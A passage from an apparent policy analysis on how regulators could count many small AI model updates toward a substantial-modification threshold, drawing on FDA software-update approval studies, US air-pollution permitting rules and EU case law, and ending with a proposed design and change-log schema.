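|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline | Before release 4 | Never | Never |
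| Time window | Before release 4 | Never | Never |
| Splitting ban | Before release 1 if the developer planned all four together, otherwise never | Never | Never |
| Calendar | Month 12 | Month 12 | Month 12 |
| Movement cap | Before release 4 | Before release 4, which is the reversal | Never |

The fixed baseline works well in the simple example because it depends only on how much the product differs from the baseline version, regardless of the number of steps. But as with the FDA's baseline, the count restarts if the regulator clears the fourth version, and another fourfold rise would take the score to about 20 times its original level. A cap, by contrast, stays the same until the regulator decides to change it.

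The time window works only if the changes come quickly. With a release every five months, no 12-month period contains more than three releases, so the total in the window never passes 3.38, even if the developer continues at that pace for a decade.

A ban on splitting one large change into several small ones, like the ban for European banks' capital models, depends on what the developer intended. If four teams make small improvements independently, the developer never has to report them, even though its users end up with the same model as if it had split one large change on purpose.

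A calendar rule requires no measurement, which makes it crude but hard to evade. In the plain example, the assessment comes four months after the release that crossed the threshold. An annual assessment would also miss a dangerous change that the developer made in month 2 and withdrew in month 11.

The movement cap is flawed because it counts reversals as movement. Undoing the third release would bring the total to 5.06, so the developer would need permission to withdraw its own change. A cap on harmful movement alone, like the accuracy limits in an FDA change control plan, avoids this problem. The fixed baseline works well for a reversal if the developer restores the old version. If the developer instead trains the model further until the score comes back down, the model may differ from the old version in ways the score doesn't show.

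Changes are hardest to count together when they affect different measures. Suppose the four releases each multiply one of the following by 1.5: (1) the number of people with access to the model, (2) the number of dangerous requests each person can make, (3) the share of those requests that the model obeys and (4) the share of its answers that actually help. The expected number of successful misuses is the product of the four, so it rises to 5.06 times its old level, although no single measure has risen by more than a factor of 1.5. Multiplying the measures doesn't always work, because a model that is 1.5 times better at hacking and 1.5 times better at translating poetry isn't 2.25 times as dangerous. Somebody has to work out how the measures combine to cause harm, and the natural time to do that is during an assessment of the whole system.

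### When every update may be slightly worse

In the example so far, the developer knows each score exactly. In practice, a developer estimates each score from a sample, and no sample can prove that two versions are equally good. Regulators of drugs and devices therefore often accept a new version if tests show that it isn't worse than the old one by more than a set margin.

If each update is compared only with the previous version and may perform worse by up to a margin d, n updates can reduce performance by up to n × d. With a margin of 5 percentage points, a device that detects 90% of cases could fall to 70% after four updates, even though each one passed. Drug statisticians call this gradual loss "bio-creep".

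Random test errors make the problem worse. If a test wrongly passes 5% of bad updates, a firm that tests 26 bad updates in a year has a 74% chance of getting at least one approved.

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, examined how this could happen to medical software if an automatic policy approved its updates. They counted an update as acceptable if no measure worsened by more than a set margin and at least one improved. They simulated six policies, running each simulation 50 times with a margin of 5 points for both sensitivity and specificity.

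In one simulation, the manufacturer repeatedly proposed versions that were 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, alternating which measure got worse. Each proposal was within the margin, but every pair left both measures 1.25 points lower. In another simulation, the proposed versions improved for a while and then alternately got worse and better.

| Policy | What an update has to pass | Final sensitivity, steady decline | Final sensitivity, ups and downs |
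|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | Nothing | No better than chance | 71.1% |
| Reset | Comparison with the current version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Baseline | Comparison with the first version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Fixed | The policy allows no updates | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| BAC | Comparison with every version approved so far, under a limit on expected mistakes | 77.8% | 79.9% |
| BABR | The same comparisons, under a limit that loosens after proven improvements | 77.7% | 79.9% |

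In the simulation of steady decline, sensitivity fell by about 7 points when each update was compared with the current version. Comparing updates with the first version prevented that loss but worked badly in the other simulation. The first version there was weak, so once the software had improved, the policy allowed it to lose most of that improvement. Only the policies that compared each update with every approved version did well in both simulations. The FDA's change control plans come close to this by requiring comparison with both the original device and the latest version.

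#### A budget for mistakes

BAC stands for "bad approval count". An approval is bad if the new version is unacceptable compared with any version approved earlier. The policy keeps the expected number of bad approvals within a moving window at or below a chosen limit, which was 0.2 over 15 time steps in the simulations.

It does this by dividing the limit among the tests in the window. Each new test uses part of the 0.2, and that part becomes available again when the test drops out of the window. Divided evenly among 15 tests, the limit allows each one an error rate of about 1.3% instead of 5%. With an endless window, no part would ever become available again, and eventually the policy could hardly approve any updates.

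BABR also returns some of the budget when a new version proves strictly better than the previous benchmark. Feng and colleagues reward new benchmarks rather than new approvals so that a manufacturer can't earn credit by switching back and forth between two versions of roughly equal quality.

The authors conclude that these policies prevent bio-creep without giving up much improvement. That depends on when one looks. In a simulation where the manufacturer retrained its software on a growing set of patients, every policy that allowed updates ended with a sensitivity of 95% or 96%. Averaged over the whole run, however, sensitivity was 82.5% under BAC and 92.2% under the policy that approved everything. Patients would have spent much of the run with a worse version than the manufacturer could offer. (The simulation started with only 20 training cases, so the early updates were unusually valuable.)

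#### When the patients change too

The error limits also assume that the population stays much the same. In a simulation where the ranking of old and new versions kept changing, an update that looked better during testing could be worse by the time patients got it. BAC ended with a sensitivity of 63.3%, while keeping the first version would have given 77.3%.

*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that the earlier procedures control errors only if the data distribution stays the same over the entire period. It looks for approval policies that still work when the distribution shifts.

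Feng and colleagues doubt that a fully automatic policy can offer both fast approvals and indefinite protection. They suggest that experts do a comprehensive analysis every couple of years and that an automatic policy handle the updates in between. In terms of the five rules, this combines a calendar with comparisons against earlier versions.

### How air-pollution law adds up changes

US air-pollution law has required changes to be counted together since 1980. Under the programme called New Source Review, the operator of a large plant needs a permit before building anything that would significantly increase the plant's pollution. The permit can require costly equipment, so operators have a reason to stay below the threshold.

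eCFR's *Prevention of significant deterioration of air quality* sets out a two-step test. The operator first works out whether the project itself would raise emissions of a pollutant by a significant amount, such as 40 tons a year for nitrogen oxides. If so, the operator adds the plant's other recent increases and subtracts its recent decreases. The project needs a permit under this rule only if the net increase is also significant. Changes count as recent if they occur between five years before construction begins and the date the new emissions start.

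Suppose a factory plans a furnace that would emit 60 tons of nitrogen oxides a year:

| Change | Tons a year |
|---|---|
| New furnace | +60 |
| Kiln added three years ago | +15 |
| Old boiler closed four years ago | −50 |
| Net increase | +25 |

The furnace goes ahead without the permit. If the boiler had closed seven years ago, its closure would no longer count, the net increase would be 75 tons, and the operator would need the permit.

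The operator can subtract a reduction in pollution only if it is enforceable by the time construction begins and matters about as much for public health as the increase it offsets. The operator can't subtract a reduction that the authorities already relied on when they issued a permit that is still in force, or the part of a reduction that only brings pollution down to the legal limit.

An operator looks at the five-year window only if its current project is significant by itself, so the window can miss gradual growth. Five unrelated projects of 39 tons each would add 195 tons, almost five times the threshold, but none of them would require the operator to check the window.

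The baseline is also generous to operators. Most may use their average emissions over any 24 consecutive months in the past ten years, or the past five for power plants. If a factory emitted 500 tons a year in its busiest period and 460 recently, a project that raises emissions to 530 counts as an increase of 30 tons, not 70.

An operator can instead accept a plantwide limit for a pollutant, and the ordinary two-step test no longer applies to that pollutant. This limit is the closest thing in the programme to a cap set in advance.

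### Which changes belong to one project

The first step excludes small projects, so the definition of a single project matters a great deal. An operator that wanted to add 70 tons could call it two projects of 35 tons each.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) counts changes together if they are "substantially related", technically or economically, according to its *Prevention of Significant Deterioration (PSD) and Nonattainment New Source Review (NNSR)* (2018). Signs of this are that the operator planned the changes jointly, that they involve connected equipment, or that one would lose much of its benefit without the other. Changes aren't grouped just because they happen at the same time. The EPA presumes that changes three or more years apart are separate, but evidence of a single plan carried out in phases can overturn that presumption.

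The agency chose three years partly because industrial plants tend to plan major work in cycles of several years. The same period would make little sense for software, because a firm that releases every two weeks makes 78 releases in three years.

The EPA took more than a decade to settle on this test. It proposed a version in 2006, issued it in January 2009 and suspended it within weeks, after the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, objected. The group argued that the Clean Air Act covers "any physical change", so small changes could count as one change even if they weren't substantially related. In 2010 the EPA largely agreed and proposed to revoke the test, noting that it had only anecdotal evidence that the older approach confused anyone. In 2018 it reversed itself and kept the test, reasoning that anecdotal evidence of confusion still counted as evidence.

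The EPA also rejected grouping all changes that served a plant's "overall basic purpose", a much broader test that could be read into a 1993 memorandum about a 3M research site in Minnesota. That test would group almost everything, because nearly everything a firm does to a product serves its basic purpose. The test would have the same problem with an AI model, where each update is supposed to make the model more useful.

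#### Grouping changes to make them look smaller

The usual worry is that a firm will split a large change into smaller ones. Under a rule the EPA adopted in 2020, an operator may also gain by combining changes, because decreases within a project now count at the first step as well.

The federal appeals court in Washington upheld this rule on 28 July 2026. Its judgment, reproduced in FindLaw's *Environmental Defense Fund v. Environmental Protection Agency*, gives the example of a plant that makes three changes, of +30, +60 and −25 tons, when the threshold is 40 tons.

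| How the operator groups the changes | Result at the first step |
|---|---|
| Each change separately | The 60-ton change goes to the second step |
| +60 and −25 together, +30 separately | 35 and 30 tons, so neither goes further |
| All three together | 65 tons, so the project goes to the second step |

With the middle grouping, emissions rise by 65 tons and the operator never reaches the second step. Several environmental groups argued that this encourages operators to group unrelated activities, since the "substantially related" test isn't binding. The court replied that operators must still follow the legal definitions of a modification and a project, that violators face enforcement, and that the test is "far from toothless". The EPA had considered making the test binding but withdrew the proposal in 2025, saying that neither kind of misgrouping had appeared in past permit decisions.

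That last argument is weaker than it looks, because an operator that groups its changes cleverly enough can avoid needing this permit. Most evidence of misgrouping would therefore be outside the applications for it.

The timing of decreases was also disputed. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, has been building two gas turbines at its Cumberland coal plant without the permit by counting reductions that will come later. The old and new units can both run until it retires the old ones. The court accepted that such delays might break the law in particular cases, but the groups had challenged the rule as a whole, not its use at Cumberland. An AI developer would be doing the equivalent if it released a more capable model now and offset the increase in risk with a safeguard promised for next year.

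The programme's record-keeping rule would transfer well. An operator that expects a project to reach at least half the significance threshold (20 tons for nitrogen oxides) must keep detailed records even if it concludes that it needs no permit. Inspectors can then concentrate on the projects where a small error of judgement would have mattered.

#### The European ruling on Ireland

EU law has a broader principle against splitting projects. In *Commission of the European Communities v Ireland* (1999), case C-392/96, the Commission challenged how Ireland had applied the directive requiring environmental assessments of certain projects. Irish law exempted some types of project below a set size. According to the environmental news site edie, the European Court of Justice agreed that such thresholds ignored cumulative effects and would let developers avoid an assessment by splitting projects.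 It also found size alone a poor test, because even a small project can do serious damage in a sensitive place.

The European Court of Justice reasoned that if a country ignores cumulative effects, all projects of a certain type may escape assessment even though together they are likely to have significant effects. This goes further than a ban on splitting projects, since the projects could belong to unconnected developers. For example, if the threshold is 50 hectares and ten landowners each clear 40 hectares of the same valley, they clear 400 hectares in total without any of them splitting a project or reaching the threshold.

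The case concerns environmental law and isn't binding under the AI Act, but its reasoning would fit the chain of firms that each add slightly less than a third to a general-purpose model's training compute. A rule about cumulative effects would cover that chain, which an anti-splitting rule aimed at one firm's intentions would miss.

### Schnurr's periodic reassessment

In a paper for CERRE, Schnurr proposes a version of the calendar rule for high-risk systems under the AI Act. Routine updates would stay outside the rule on substantial modification, but the AI Office could consider a "backstop mechanism" in which firms or authorities periodically check whether updates that were not substantial individually had added up to a substantial modification. Schnurr says the benefit must be weighed against the extra compliance burden, and leaves the details open.

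The burden of a cumulative check looks modest for a firm that updates often. If the check takes 120 hours, three times as long as a full evaluation of one update, it would add to the 104 hours a year that the urgent-care firm already spends screening its 26 updates.

| Approach | Hours a year | Average time before the firm notices that it has crossed the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Screen each update | 104 | It may never notice |
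| Screen each update, with one cumulative check a year | 224 | 6 months |
| Screen each update, with two cumulative checks a year | 344 | 3 months |
| Evaluate every update fully | 1,040 | None, if it compares each with the assessed version |

If a crossing is equally likely on any date, a second check each year halves the delay. The check takes 120 hours, which seems worthwhile for a product that gives medical advice but not for a tool that ranks applicants for three vacancies a year. The interval between checks should probably depend on how many people the product affects and how fast it changes.

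When a check finds that small changes have together crossed the threshold, the firm may already have been supplying an unassessed system for months. If that finding exposes the firm to penalties for those months, it has a strong incentive to conclude that the threshold wasn't crossed. A firm that finds and reports a crossing on schedule should therefore get a fixed period to complete the new assessment, and the regulator should penalize only firms that skip the check or hide its result.

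The baseline matters as much as the interval between checks. Each check should compare the product with the version in the last conformity assessment, not with the version at the previous check. But the Act's definition uses the words "a change", and a firm could argue that this doesn't cover a series of small changes. The Commission could adopt the opposite reading in guidance, though only a court could settle the point.

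The proposal is worth adopting with these additions, because without them it could become an annual form on which firms routinely confirm that little has changed.

### A combination for a model that changes every two weeks

No existing law combines the counting rules as described here. This analysis uses invented thresholds to consider what might suit an AI model that its developer updates every two weeks.

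- **Fixed baseline.** The developer compares every release with the last fully assessed version, separately for each dangerous ability and each safeguard. For safeguards, it also compares with the best version released since then, so that it can't lose an improvement unnoticed. A measure that crosses its threshold requires prior notice.
- **Half-way mark.** A measure that gets half-way to its threshold requires a full test file, which the developer keeps for inspectors.
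- **Listed changes.** Some changes require notice whatever the scores, such as a new underlying model or access to customers' email. The splitting ban applies here, so giving the model access to email in three stages counts as one change.
- **Calendar.** Every six months, assessors test the whole system, including how changes on different measures combine. Only this assessment can move the baseline.
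- **Cap.** The regulator sets an outer limit on harmful behaviour, and a new baseline doesn't move it.
- **Repairs.** A change that only reduces a harm can go out at once, and the developer records it afterwards.

The time window has no place in this design. A fixed baseline catches quick changes just as well and slow ones better.

Suppose the threshold for a dangerous ability is a fourfold rise. The half-way mark is then a twofold rise, because the scale is multiplicative. Suppose also that the threshold for the share of dangerous requests the model obeys is a rise of 1 percentage point, which puts the half-way mark at 0.5 percentage points.

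| Release | Change | Ability compared with baseline | Dangerous requests obeyed | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | | 1.0 | 2.0% | |
| 1 | Further training | 1.5 | 2.1% | Log it |
| 2 | Looser filter | 1.5 | 2.8% | Log it and keep a full test file |
| 3 | Filter repaired | 1.5 | 2.2% | Release it at once and log it |
| 4 | Further training | 2.25 | 2.2% | Log it and keep a full test file |
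| 5 | Access to customers' email | 2.25 | 2.2% | Give prior notice, because the change is on the list |
| 6 | Further training | 3.38 | 2.3% | Log it and keep a full test file |
| 7 | Further training | 5.06 | 2.4% | Give prior notice |

The regulator gets two notices for seven releases. If the developer compared each release only with the one before, the regulator would hear only about the email access.

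The cap matters over several assessments. If the share of dangerous requests obeyed rose by 0.9 points between consecutive assessments, no single increase would cross the 1-point threshold, but the share would reach 4.7% after three rounds. With a cap of 4%, the developer would have to stop during the third round.

Such frequent testing requires more test cases. If the developer allowed itself an expected 0.2 mistakes a year, as in BAC, and spread them over 26 releases, each test could have an error rate of only about 0.8%. To keep an 80% chance of passing an update that is truly no worse, the developer would need roughly 70% more test cases than for an error rate of 5%. The extra cases are affordable if a computer can mark the answers, but expensive if doctors have to.

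#### What the change log would have to contain

All of these rules depend on data that the developer must collect at each release, because it often can't reconstruct the data later. CERRE's paper sorts changes into four layers: the model, the system around it, the safeguards, and the arrangements for human oversight and accountability. A log of changes could use the same layers.

| Entry in the log | Why the regulator needs it |
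|---|---|
| Exact identifiers for the new version, the previous one and the baseline, with all three kept in working order | To repeat any comparison |
| Layer and component changed | To spot listed changes and changes outside the model |
| Dates of the decision and the release, and the share of users who received it | To check waiting periods and find trials on live users |
| Purpose, project and budget, with links to changes planned alongside it | To detect splitting and convenient grouping |
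| Result on every measure, for each group of users, with the number of test cases and the margin of error | To add up small movements and find harm to one group |
| Version of each test, and whether developers had already used its cases | To tell real improvement from familiarity with the test |
| Earlier changes that this one reverses, and whether it restores the old version exactly | To decide how much credit a reversal deserves |
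| Testers' doubts, and the name of the person who decided that no notice was necessary | To examine the judgement behind a borderline case |
| Other products known to rely on the output | To warn their makers, as in the case of the hospital's risk score |

The developer could keep most of this record confidential, give the regulator access on request, and provide a short summary at each six-monthly assessment. Much of the information already exists in the tools engineers use to manage code and experiments. Those tools don't record the links between related changes, and a developer with something to hide would be most likely to leave that entry blank. Inspectors could check it against planning documents and budgets, which is roughly how the EPA looks for a single project behind several permits.

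A log like this would also help the regulator correct its thresholds. After a year, the regulator could check how far each update that turned out to be harmful had moved the measures. If most had stayed below the half-way mark, the thresholds would be too high or the developer would be measuring the wrong things.
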